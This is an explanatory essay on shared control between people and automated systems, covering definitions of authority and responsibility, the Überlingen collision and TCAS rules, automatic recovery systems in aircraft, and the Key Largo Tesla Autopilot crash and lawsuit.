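# Shared control between autonomous systems and their users: who decides when a networked system acts alone

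## What it means to share control with a machine

Many machines now act partly on their own and partly on someone's instructions. Lane-keeping systems steer cars, insulin pumps adjust doses, and software agents send messages from a user's account. In the widest sense, shared control is any arrangement that divides control of such a system between people and the machine. A network connection brings in further parties, such as the manufacturer, a service provider, an operator in another city or a public authority.

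In a rented flat with a connected thermostat, the resident, the device and the provider (the company that runs the app and servers) can all change the temperature. The resident turns the dial to 21 °C. The device has recorded that the flat is usually empty on Tuesday afternoons, so it lowers the target to 16 °C when its sensor registers no movement. The provider can send a new schedule or upper limit at any time. One Tuesday the resident is at home, asleep with flu, and the flat cools to 16 °C. The resident could have turned the dial if awake, the device could have heated the room if its program had not lowered the target, and the provider could have changed the program but knew nothing about this flat. People could reasonably disagree about which of the three decided the temperature that afternoon and who should answer for it.

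### Sharing and trading

The vocabulary for such cases comes from remote-controlled machinery. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where engineers worked on systems for space-station operations that registered an operator's inputs, inferred the intended task and adjusted the commands to fit it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance, contains the distinction the field still uses between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer share control when they are "working on the same task at the same time" (quoted in de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*), as two people do when they carry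 a table together. They trade control when they work on the same task at different times, as two drivers do when they take turns at the wheel.

When a computer and a person share control, the computer can reduce the person's effort or extend what the person can do. When they trade control, the computer can stand by as a backup or replace the person.

Trading control has its own weak point, the handover. Engineers at MIT ran into this problem in the late 1970s with an experimental system for remote manipulation. An operator could interrupt a running program by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. The stick's position at that moment might not match the remote arm's, so the engineers had to give the takeover a separate state in the software, in which the system removed the mismatch before work continued.

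Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, found that researchers in different fields had no common definition of shared control, and they proposed a stricter one. Under their definition, the person and the robot must interact at the same time, both must take part in the whole cycle of perceiving and acting, and either must be able to carry out the task alone under ideal circumstances.

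Traded control fails the first of these conditions because the person leaves the task and returns later. Warning systems and decision support fail the second because they help the person perceive but leave the action to that person. The computers that stabilise some high-performance aircraft fail the third because no pilot could take over their work if they stopped.

By this definition, the thermostat is not an example of shared control, because the resident and the device take turns. De Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use the term for any system in which the automation is imperfect and a person has a vital role. This loose use persists. Hagenow and colleagues collected 195 papers on shared control, or the near-synonym "shared autonomy", from three robotics venues between 2020 and 2024. They classed 32 as blending the inputs of person and machine, and 12 as traded control,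 which the strict definition excludes. Readers therefore have to check which sense a writer means.

One system can also combine sharing and trading. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver who shares the steering with a lane-keeping system, feeling its corrective forces through the wheel, and trades control of the speed with adaptive cruise control, which manages the distance to the car ahead. Which arrangement is better for cars is disputed. Abbink and colleagues think that, in general, trading is preferable where the machine can reliably recognise that it needs help and the person has enough time to return to the task. They expect sharing to be safest where conditions can change rapidly in ways the designers did not foresee. They hope that sharing solves the known problems of trading, but concede that solid evidence for this is lacking, partly because researchers had usually compared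 sharing with manual control rather than with trading.

### How a computer blends two commands

In one common form of sharing, a computer takes a weighted average of what the person asks for and what the machine has calculated:

u = a · (human input) + (1 − a) · (machine input)

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and a is a number between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the person has full control, and at a = 0 the machine does. Some papers reverse this scale. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a coefficient of 1 means full robot control.

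Suppose the user of a powered wheelchair pushes the joystick for a left turn of 30 degrees per second, while the chair's obstacle-avoidance program calculates that 10 would be safer. If the user's command has a weight of a = 0.7 and the program's has the remaining 0.3, the chair turns at 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 degrees per second. With a = 0.2, the same joystick movement produces a noticeably slower turn of 14 degrees per second.

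Averaging can also go wrong. If there is a pillar straight ahead, the user may steer 20 degrees to the left while the program steers 20 degrees to the right. Either command alone would miss the pillar, but with a = 0.5 they cancel out (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 0) and the chair drives straight into it.

Much therefore depends on how the system sets the weight a. *SAPS* (2026) credits the roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa with the general idea of an "arbitration function" that combines the operator's input with the robot's. It also applies blending to a large pretrained model that proposes robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns from demonstrations, the weight changes from moment to moment. The operator gains control when their movement diverges from the robot's prediction, when the robot's program is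 highly uncertain, or when they push hard. The software makes these changes gradually so that the operator can react to them.

In some shared-control systems, an operator can regain control by pushing harder, but only because an engineer wrote a rule that gives the operator more control in response. The formula for sharing control describes how much each side contributes, but it does not specify who may change the rule.

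### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

Researchers who worked on highly automated cars in the European project HAVEit, around 2010, separated four things that ordinary speech tends to run together:

- Ability means having the skill, information, time and tools to perceive what is happening, choose the right action and carry it out.
- Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do. Control authority covers action within the current division of control. Change authority is the right to alter that division, for example to take over, hand back or lock the other party out.
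- Control is the influence that a party actually exerts on the situation.
- Responsibility is the duty that someone assigns to a party beforehand, and the answerability or blame that falls on it afterwards.

A party has control only if it is able to act, has the authority to act, and does act.

The framework also sets an order of size:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

No one should be held responsible for more than they were allowed to control, or be allowed to control more than they can handle. The thermostat shows what happens when either condition is not met.

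Responsibility exceeds authority when someone is liable for a problem they have no power to fix. Suppose a landlord locks the thermostat at 17 °C with a code, and the lease makes the resident liable for damp. The resident sees the damp and knows that more heat would help, but cannot change the setting. The landlord can, but has little reason to because the resident pays for the damage, so the damp stays.

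Authority can also exceed ability. The provider allows a night-shift technician to shut down any boiler remotely, but the technician's screen shows only an error code, and the same code can mean a dangerous fault or a dirty sensor. The technician will sometimes shut down a sound boiler in a frost and sometimes leave a dangerous one running. More permission would not help, because the technician lacks information.

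Designers sometimes break the order on purpose. In HAVEit's emergency mode, the automation took over when the driver could not react in time, yet the driver kept the right to take control back. This was inconsistent with the strict rule because the driver's authority exceeded their ability at that moment. The designers accepted the inconsistency because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation. The rule also calls for caution because, if authority is to shrink whenever ability does, someone has to judge that ability, and whoever does so acquires change authority.

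The driver and the automation also need to agree on who is in control. If the driver thinks the automation is steering while the software has registered the driver as in control, nobody steers. If both act as if in charge, the conflict is usually easier to notice and resolve. To prevent the first case, HAVEit kept the automation in control until it detected a clear sign that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal, or a button press.

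Unlike the other three, responsibility cannot rest with a machine, so it falls on the people and organisations behind it. Developers are commonly answerable for the machine behaving correctly within the relevant standards, and the operator for using it as the manual describes. People express this division in words before an accident, but afterwards a court may have to assign each party a percentage of the responsibility. Researchers have also proposed numerical measures of causal responsibility.

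### Why one scale of automation is not enough

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for its ten levels of automation. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the levels were a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. In the condensed form that most later writers use, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so at level 9 only if its program selects the information. At level 10 the computer acts without reference to the person.

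The scale is useful for describing a single decision, such as whether to lower the heating now, but it doesn't show who chose the level. Residents at the same level can therefore have very different amounts of control. For example, the thermostats in two flats might both be at level 6, where they announce that they will lower the target to 16 °C in ten minutes unless the resident cancels. In one flat, the resident can open the settings and require approval first, which is level 5. In the other, only the provider can change the setting, and the provider can move the thermostat to level 7 overnight.

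In normal driving, only the driver of a HAVEit car could switch between its three modes, though the automation could suggest a switch. In an emergency, the automation could also change the mode. Giving each mode a level number would not show this difference in who can change modes.

Critics have faulted the levels for giving designers no guidance on how to use them, but according to the textbook, that was never the original report's purpose. Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale. He separates the level of automation from the level of human control and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both. A camera that sets focus and exposure while the photographer chooses the picture and the moment would fit this description. The second dimension is an improvement, but it doesn't specify which human has control. Among the resident, the landlord and the provider's technician,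 more control for one can mean less for another.

### What a network adds

When a machine has no network connection, its designers do most of their work before anyone uses it. They decide how the user and the machine will share control, and they revisit that decision later, after complaints or an accident. Between those times, only the user and the machine are involved. A network changes this in four ways.

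People can control a networked system without being present. A landlord can lower the heating from another country, and the resident may not be able to tell whether a person, a schedule or a fault caused the change.

The rules that divide control between a system and its user can change while the system is in use. A software update can remove an override, add a limit or change a default without any visible change to the device, and this may happen overnight while the resident is asleep. In practice, whoever can publish the update has the authority to change the rules, regardless of what is written in the manual.

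A faulty update can make many thermostats fail together, leaving 100,000 flats cold in the same hour. If the provider's helpline can deal with 200 callers an hour, it needs 500 hours to reach them all. Residents who might have coped with a single broken thermostat, with the provider's normal help, can no longer rely on that help. Losing the connection can have a similar effect. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) cites a simulation of an air traffic network in which conflicts between aircraft rose above their normal rate within one minute of a communication failure, and at least fourfold within five minutes.

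Finally, help from far away may arrive late. Tabassum and Bai study a drone that a pilot flies from the ground and that also carries a computer for avoiding collisions. A signal may take between 0.2 and 10 seconds to travel to the pilot and back. When another aircraft approaches, it may be desirable to let the pilot choose the manoeuvre, but the choice is useless if it arrives too late. In that case the pilot has the authority to choose but lacks the ability, which depends partly on having enough time.

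Their solution is a separate program, an "allocation agent", that stands between the pilot and the onboard computer. It uses a map, calculated in advance, of how long the drone can safely wait in each situation. The calculation uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It describes an encounter by the two aircraft's relative position and altitude, their relative vertical speed, and the other aircraft's speed and heading. It moves forward one second at a time, treats the other aircraft's next movement as random, and compares waiting with evading. The penalty for waiting grows as the expected distance between the aircraft shrinks. If the pilot's command arrives in time, the software blends it with the onboard computer's solution and gives priority to the pilot's intention. Otherwise, the onboard computer acts alone.

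In 10,000 simulated encounters, the arrangement produced no near mid-air collisions, and the drone used pilot commands 15.81% more than with the onboard system alone. On average, it carried out the command in the pilot's preferred way in 84% of instances. The waiting times depend on a preset table of how other aircraft are likely to move, so the same wait could be too long if an aircraft behaves differently.

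The pilot in this design has control authority for as long as the map allows. The allocation agent decides when that authority ends, under a rule that its designers wrote before the flight. The pilot and the drone do "share control", but that description leaves out the designers, whose rule determines when the pilot loses it.

Four questions bring such parties into view. They apply to any networked system that acts alone, and the flat with the sick resident shows how the answers can differ:

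- Who was able to act? The device was. The resident was too, but only when awake. The provider had the tools and lacked the information.
- Who was allowed to act? The resident and the device both were, and nothing told the resident which of them would prevail on a Tuesday afternoon.
- Who could change that? The provider could, for every flat at once, by sending an update. The resident could only if the settings offered the choice.
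- Who answered for the outcome? The resident bore the cold. Whether anyone else owed an explanation or a remedy depends on the contract and the law, and on whether someone had assigned that duty before the flat went cold.

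## The Überlingen collision: an automatic warning against a controller's order

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided almost 35,000 feet above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. The passenger jet, a Tupolev Tu-154M, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people. The cargo jet, a Boeing 757, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. In the last minute before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich ordered the Tupolev's crew to descend, while a warning device in their cockpit instructed them to climb. They obeyed the controller and descended. The Boeing was also descending, because its crew had followed their own device's instruction to do so.

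Neither device could move the controls. Each selected a manoeuvre that a pilot had to fly, so person and machine shared control only in the broad sense of the term.

### How TCAS works

The device was TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart, and it uses no equipment on the ground. Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies to queries with the aircraft's altitude. The TCAS computer queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, then uses the reply time to calculate each aircraft's distance and a directional antenna to find its direction.

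Every second, the computer recalculates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest. If they will pass too close vertically, it warns the crew in two stages. At cruising height, a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") comes about 48 seconds before the closest point and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. A resolution advisory follows at about 35 seconds and instructs them to climb or descend. The jets over Überlingen were approaching each other at about 710 knots (nautical miles per hour) and were 7.11 nautical miles apart when the resolution advisories came:

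7.11 ÷ 710 × 3,600 ≈ 36 seconds

When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate through the transponders so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The software tries to keep the flight paths from crossing, so the lower aircraft normally goes down. Over Überlingen the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its crew received the instruction to descend and the other crew the instruction to climb.

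The software assumes the pilot will start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. If that rate is not enough, a stronger advisory raises the target to 2,500. The version on both aircraft could also reverse its advice, but only under strict conditions.

### The last two minutes

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the collision from flight recorders, cockpit voice recordings, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

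The Swiss air traffic company Skyguide controlled this piece of German airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on the night shift, and one had gone to rest at about 21:15 (all times are UTC). Controllers had done this on quiet nights for years, and managers tolerated the unofficial practice. The remaining controller was handling the whole airspace when a delayed Airbus approached Friedrichshafen airport. He then had to work at two adjacent desks, on two radio frequencies.

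Technicians were also altering the control system that night. They had put the radar into a fallback mode without its visual conflict alert, which would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not realise the alert was missing. They had also switched off the main telephone lines, and a fault in the backup system delayed him as he tried to call Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe received their own conflict alert at 21:33:24 and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They did not broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, because the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

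| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:18 | The Tupolev's crew notice an aircraft on their TCAS display, about 27 nautical miles away. |
| 21:34:42 | Both TCAS devices issue "traffic, traffic". |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet and mentions crossing traffic. Before he finishes, the instructor in the right-hand seat tells the pilot flying to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's pilot pushes the control column forward. At the same moment TCAS issues "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing. |
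| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb advisory. The instructor replies: "He is guiding us down". |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order, and the instructor acknowledges it. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues "increase descent" in the Boeing, and its pilot complies. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb" in the Tupolev. Only the copilot comments. |
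| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The controller's order reached the Tupolev's crew seven seconds before the climb advisory. They had been watching the other aircraft and expected to have to avoid it, so they accepted the order. The BFU assumes that they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot flying briefly pulled the column back. This may have been a late reaction to the advisory, but the investigators thought he was only steadying the descent.

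Either set of instructions alone could have prevented the collision. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The controller's order came too late to preserve the prescribed distance, but the BFU concluded that it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev would then have passed below the Boeing, which would have stayed level. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS.

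TCAS didn't reverse its advice as both aircraft descended. A reversal required, among other things, a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction, and the aircraft stayed closer than that. The designers had set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, the modified software reversed the advice, and this would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had complied.

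### What each party could see

The Tupolev's crew had the most information. They could see the Boeing's flashing lights, and their display showed it at the same altitude, but in the dark they could not judge by eye whether it was climbing or descending. They knew about both instructions but could not see that the Boeing's crew had been advised to descend. They could only have inferred this from knowing how TCAS coordinates its advice. The Boeing's crew later reported their descent on the shared frequency, but nobody in the Tupolev reacted, either because the message was hard to make out or because the crew were too stressed to grasp it.

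The Boeing's copilot had gone to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit 12 seconds before the traffic advisory, so the captain flew the descent alone at first. He could not report the descent at once because the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency.

The controller could not see the TCAS advice because the system had no automatic link to the ground. He depended on a radio report, which came 23 seconds after the advisory. The two Boeing pilots spoke over each other at the start of the message, and a call from the Airbus, received at the other desk, covered the rest. His radar image refreshed only every 12 seconds. The refresh at 21:35:12 showed the Boeing 100 feet low, within the normal tolerance. Its descent became visible at 21:35:24, eight seconds before the collision. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem,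 and turned back to the Airbus.

He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead and to their right when it was ahead and to their left, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

### What the rules said about whom to obey

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the common rules of flying, had covered TCAS in several inconsistent documents. Its operating procedures for pilots described TCAS as an aid and preserved the captain's "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. An attachment to a mainly technical volume warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to a resolution advisory. None of these documents set out what a pilot should do when a controller's order contradicted TCAS.

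A different ICAO document prohibited controllers from trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. It also said that once an aircraft left its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller was no longer responsible for separating it from others affected by its manoeuvre. As that rule was worded, the Zurich controller's responsibility for keeping the Boeing away from the Tupolev ended about half a minute before the collision, but he had no way of knowing this.

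The Tupolev's operations manual contained the same contradiction. It described correctly following air traffic control's instructions, together with keeping a visual lookout, as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional instrument. One table labelled the response to a climb advisory a recommendation, but another page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to TCAS. The device's manufacturer called it a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first.

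The Boeing's crew had clearer guidance. Their airline's manual prohibited manoeuvring against a resolution advisory, and they had practised the response in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a course but had not practised in a simulator, because their airline had none with TCAS. Russia did not require TCAS on domestic flights, and the instructor had made only four flights abroad with TCAS-equipped aircraft that year.

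The airline's documents named the pilot in the left-hand seat, who was flying under supervision, as commander of the Tupolev. The aviation ministry's documents named the instructor, and the BFU agreed with the ministry. The copilot, who was sitting behind them with no official function, twice drew attention to the climb advisory, but the investigators judged that his remarks were not forceful enough to make the instructor reconsider.

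The BFU listed the controller's late action and the Tupolev's descent against its TCAS instruction as immediate causes. It named the contradictory rules and Skyguide's night staffing as systemic causes. It argued that in this situation the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give", though it did not reject the captain's final authority in principle.

### A near miss in Japan and a new rule

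A very similar conflict had happened in Japan 17 months earlier, on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller wanted a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend but gave the order to a Boeing 747 of the same airline. The 747's TCAS issued a climb advisory, but its captain followed the controller's order and descended. The DC-10's crew followed their own advisory, which was also to descend. The aircraft narrowly missed each other after the 747's captain saw the danger in daylight and dived. The dive injured about 100 people. Japanese investigators had not yet published their final report when the Überlingen collision happened.

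In October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories even when a controller instructs otherwise. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, and pilots must now follow the advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, written by American-trained pilots, notes that they had always put TCAS first and that ICAO now agrees.

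Under the rule, the pilot still flies the aircraft but has little choice about how to respond to a warning. The rule works because each crew can now expect the other to follow it. When the Tupolev's instructor used his own judgement, he undermined the manoeuvre the Boeing's crew were relying on.

### Who answered for the collision

Under German law, the BFU investigated to prevent further accidents and had no power to assign blame. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. In February 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed the controller.

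A court in Konstanz held in 2006 that the German state was liable to the Tupolev's airline, even though a Swiss company had employed the controller. In September 2007, a Swiss court in Bülach convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Of those convicted, three managers received suspended prison sentences and the fourth employee was fined.

The people convicted in this case could have changed the conditions in the control room. The controller could have called his colleague back from the lounge, but he did not know in advance how much equipment the technicians' work would put out of service. Managers could have required two controllers at the desks throughout the night. After the near miss of 2001, Japan's courts instead convicted the trainee and the supervising controller, and the Supreme Court upheld those convictions in 2010.

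### Whether pilots now comply

Despite the 2003 rule, some crews still respond to advisories late, too weakly or in the wrong direction. Eurocontrol and the airline association IATA have published guidance to help airlines measure compliance from their own flight data. Any compliance rate depends heavily on what counts as following an advisory.

The standard response to the warning starts within five seconds and changes the vertical speed at about a quarter of normal gravity, or roughly 8 feet per second every second. Reaching the required 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, then takes about three more seconds, for a total of about eight. The captain of the Boeing over Überlingen started within two seconds but took at least twelve to reach the full rate. The BFU judged that he had reacted correctly, yet an automatic check with an eight-second limit would count him as late. A check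 of direction alone would pass him and fail the Tupolev's pilot.

### From advice to automatic action

One response to slow or wrong pilot reactions is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. The Boeing's captain had to switch off the autopilot before descending by hand. Airbus introduced an alternative on the A380 in 2009 and later offered it on other models. When an advisory comes while the autopilot is on, the autopilot flies the climb or descent and the pilots monitor it. They can still disconnect it and fly by hand.

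This helps most when pilots hesitate or handle the aircraft clumsily. It might not have saved the Tupolev, because its pilot switched off the autopilot's vertical control to descend just as the advisory came, and an autopilot cannot fly the manoeuvre once it is off.

The US Air Force has gone further with its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which it began to install in F-16 fighters in 2014. The onboard computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began an emergency recovery now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The system takes control only when the predicted path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground. It rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up at about five times normal gravity, and then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it during the manoeuvre.

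The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it stay out of the pilot's way, and their third that it prevent collisions. This is why it waits so long. Fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that interfered while they still had the aircraft under control.

In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft up before the student could. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. That count depends on the judgement that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed. This is easy to accept in the Arizona case, but may be less certain where the pilot was awake and might have pulled up at the last moment.

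Garmin's Autoland, a system for smaller aircraft, takes control for much longer. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport, sends radio messages, flies the approach, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland started automatically. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and neither pilot was hurt. An automated radio message had announced that the pilot was incapacitated, so people on the ground reasonably assumed that nobody on board could fly.

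According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were conscious and able to act throughout. They left the system on because they were flying in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company has an obvious interest in presenting its crew's decision favorably. If its account is right, the system took control by itself and the pilots chose to let it continue.

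### Final authority for the human or the machine

Charles Billings, a physician who studied cockpit automation at NASA, argued that the human must remain in command and keep final authority because the human bears the ultimate responsibility for safety. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) cites Billings's 1997 book *Aviation Automation* for this argument. Billings added that people can command effectively only if they are informed about what the automation is doing, and if people and machines each have information about the other's intended actions.

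Überlingen is a serious problem for the simple claim that the pilot should have the last word, because the instructor had it and chose the wrong direction. It is a weaker objection to Billings's full position. The instructor did not know what TCAS had advised the Boeing's crew to do, so he had more authority than ability, which the rule discussed earlier forbids. A supporter of Billings could reply that designers should have shown each crew the other's advisory and sent both to the controller. The BFU did recommend sending advisories to controllers. But more information takes time to absorb, and the crew had 36 seconds, in which they were already dealing with a controller, a visual search and a disagreement in the cockpit.

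Inagaki argues that a machine may take authority on its own initiative when safety requires it. He writes about cars, where a driver may fail to brake despite a warning. A warning leaves the driver in charge, but it does not help if the driver is distracted, has too little time, or misreads it for reasons that seem sensible. Something close to the last case happened in the Tupolev, where the instructor heard the advisory and had an understandable reason for setting it aside.

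The F-16 incident over Arizona is the clearest support for Inagaki's position. The pilot was unconscious and could not exercise final authority, so insisting that he keep it would have meant letting him die. Avoiding the ground is also easier than avoiding another aircraft, because the ground does not move and no other crew has to cooperate.

The Tupolev's crew, by contrast, acted promptly, so a rule that gives the machine authority only when a person cannot act in time would not obviously have covered them. Inagaki's scheme also allows a machine to block a wrong action. He calls this soft protection if the person can override the block and hard protection if they cannot. With soft protection, an instructor who trusted the controller might have overridden the climb. Hard protection would have forced the aircraft up, but it would also enforce the advice on the rare occasions when the advice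 is dangerous. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder, for example, and ICAO's rule makes an exception for cases in which following the advice would endanger the aircraft.

Inagaki accepts that a machine can misjudge a situation. He also discusses Japanese regulators' worry that drivers will stop paying attention if a system always rescues them. He answers that emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, so a driver gains nothing by relying on it. The same is true of the F-16's recovery, but not of Autoland, which flies for many minutes and can relieve a crew of real work. The King Air's pilots seem to have used it for that reason. Whether this was overreliance or good judgement depends on how well they could have flown the approach themselves, which the safe landing does not show.

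An automatic system's authority also depends on how it detects that a person cannot act. The F-16's computer acts when almost no room is left to avoid a crash, whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or mistaken, so it doesn't need to assess the pilot. Autoland started after the cabin lost pressure, which often incapacitates pilots, though the operator said it had not done so here. The pilots could have cancelled it and had several minutes to decide. An override is much less useful to a crew that has 36 seconds left and cannot see what the other crew is doing, and ICAO made the decision in advance for that case.

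## The Key Largo crash: a driver told to supervise the car

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot system on. In Key Largo he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury in Miami held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

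### What a driver-assistance system leaves to the driver

Autopilot, the driver-assistance system in McGee's car, combined adaptive cruise control, which held a set speed and slowed for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Autopilot is Level 2, which means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and corrects the car immediately when necessary. At Level 3, the driver may look away in certain conditions until the car issues a transition demand, a request to take over within a set time.

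*Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) separates three duties that a driver normally performs together: carrying out a task, monitoring it, and keeping the vehicle safe. In the Level 2 motorway system the paper analyses, the automation steers and controls speed, but the driver remains responsible for safety and may have to act at a moment's notice.

A Level 2 system of this kind works mostly by traded control. The driver takes back both steering and speed by braking or turning the wheel. Pressing the accelerator in a Tesla, however, overrides only the cruise control. The driver then sets the speed and the cruise control no longer brakes for traffic, but Autosteer keeps steering.

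### The drive to Key Largo

McGee's commute was about 100 miles long and included a two-lane county road. He had set the cruise control to 45 mph, the road's speed limit, and then pressed the accelerator until the car reached 62, according to CleanTechnica (2025), a news site that covers electric cars. He was calling an airline to book a flight when he dropped his phone. He later said the car gave him no visual or audible warning before the crash.

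In the last seconds before the crash, McGee controlled the speed with the accelerator and Autosteer kept the car in its lane, but McGee was not watching the road. He could have stopped the car if he had looked up in time. Autopilot could slow for some obstacles, but Tesla had not designed it for roads with stop signs, and McGee had overridden the cruise control's braking by pressing the pedal.

### What Tesla told the driver

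Tesla told drivers in the owner's manual to use Autopilot only on divided highways with limited access, which have no stop signs or crossing traffic. The software did not enforce this limit, so a driver could switch Autopilot on wherever the car detected lane markings.

Tesla's advertising gave a different impression. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which a car drives on Autopilot and a caption says the person in the driver's seat is "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged the footage. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had also claimed that Autopilot was safer than a human driver and that human intervention would soon make it less safe.

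The car checked McGee's attention indirectly, by measuring the turning force of his hands on the steering wheel. Some owners imitated this force by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. If a driver ignored repeated warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot. The driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash.

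The software therefore let McGee exceed the limit that the manual set on his control authority. The strikeout suspended his use of Autopilot, but he had the change authority to end the suspension within seconds. Tesla could have changed both rules, since it wrote the software and could update it remotely.

### The arguments in court

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They had also sued McGee, who settled separately. Quimbee, a publisher of case summaries for law students, lists three alleged design defects:

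- A driver could restart Autopilot immediately after a strikeout.
- A driver could use it on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.
- It did not alert McGee or brake when it detected obstacles, including a pedestrian.

The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Judge Beth Bloom found that the warnings in the manual appeared unambiguous, but she let the claim go to the jury, partly because an owner might struggle to find them on the car's touchscreen. She dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation.

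Tesla answered that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding, had his foot on the accelerator, and was looking for a phone. McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Bloom held that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible, according to the insurance trade publication Claims Journal (2025).

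Causation was the hardest issue. One of the plaintiffs' experts argued that a longer suspension after the strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, with some reason, since people also drop phones in ordinary cars. The plaintiffs' best reply was McGee's testimony that he bent down believing the car would protect him. A driver who is steering by hand has an obvious reason not to reach for the floor at 62 mph. Still, the crash data, which could show what McGee did with his foot, could not establish what he would have done if Autopilot had been unavailable.

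### The verdict, the sums and the appeal

The jury's full award came to $329 million, according to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Of this, $200 million was punitive damages, which punish a defendant. The rest was compensatory, and Tesla owed only its 33% share:

$329 million − $200 million = $129 million

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

$42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million

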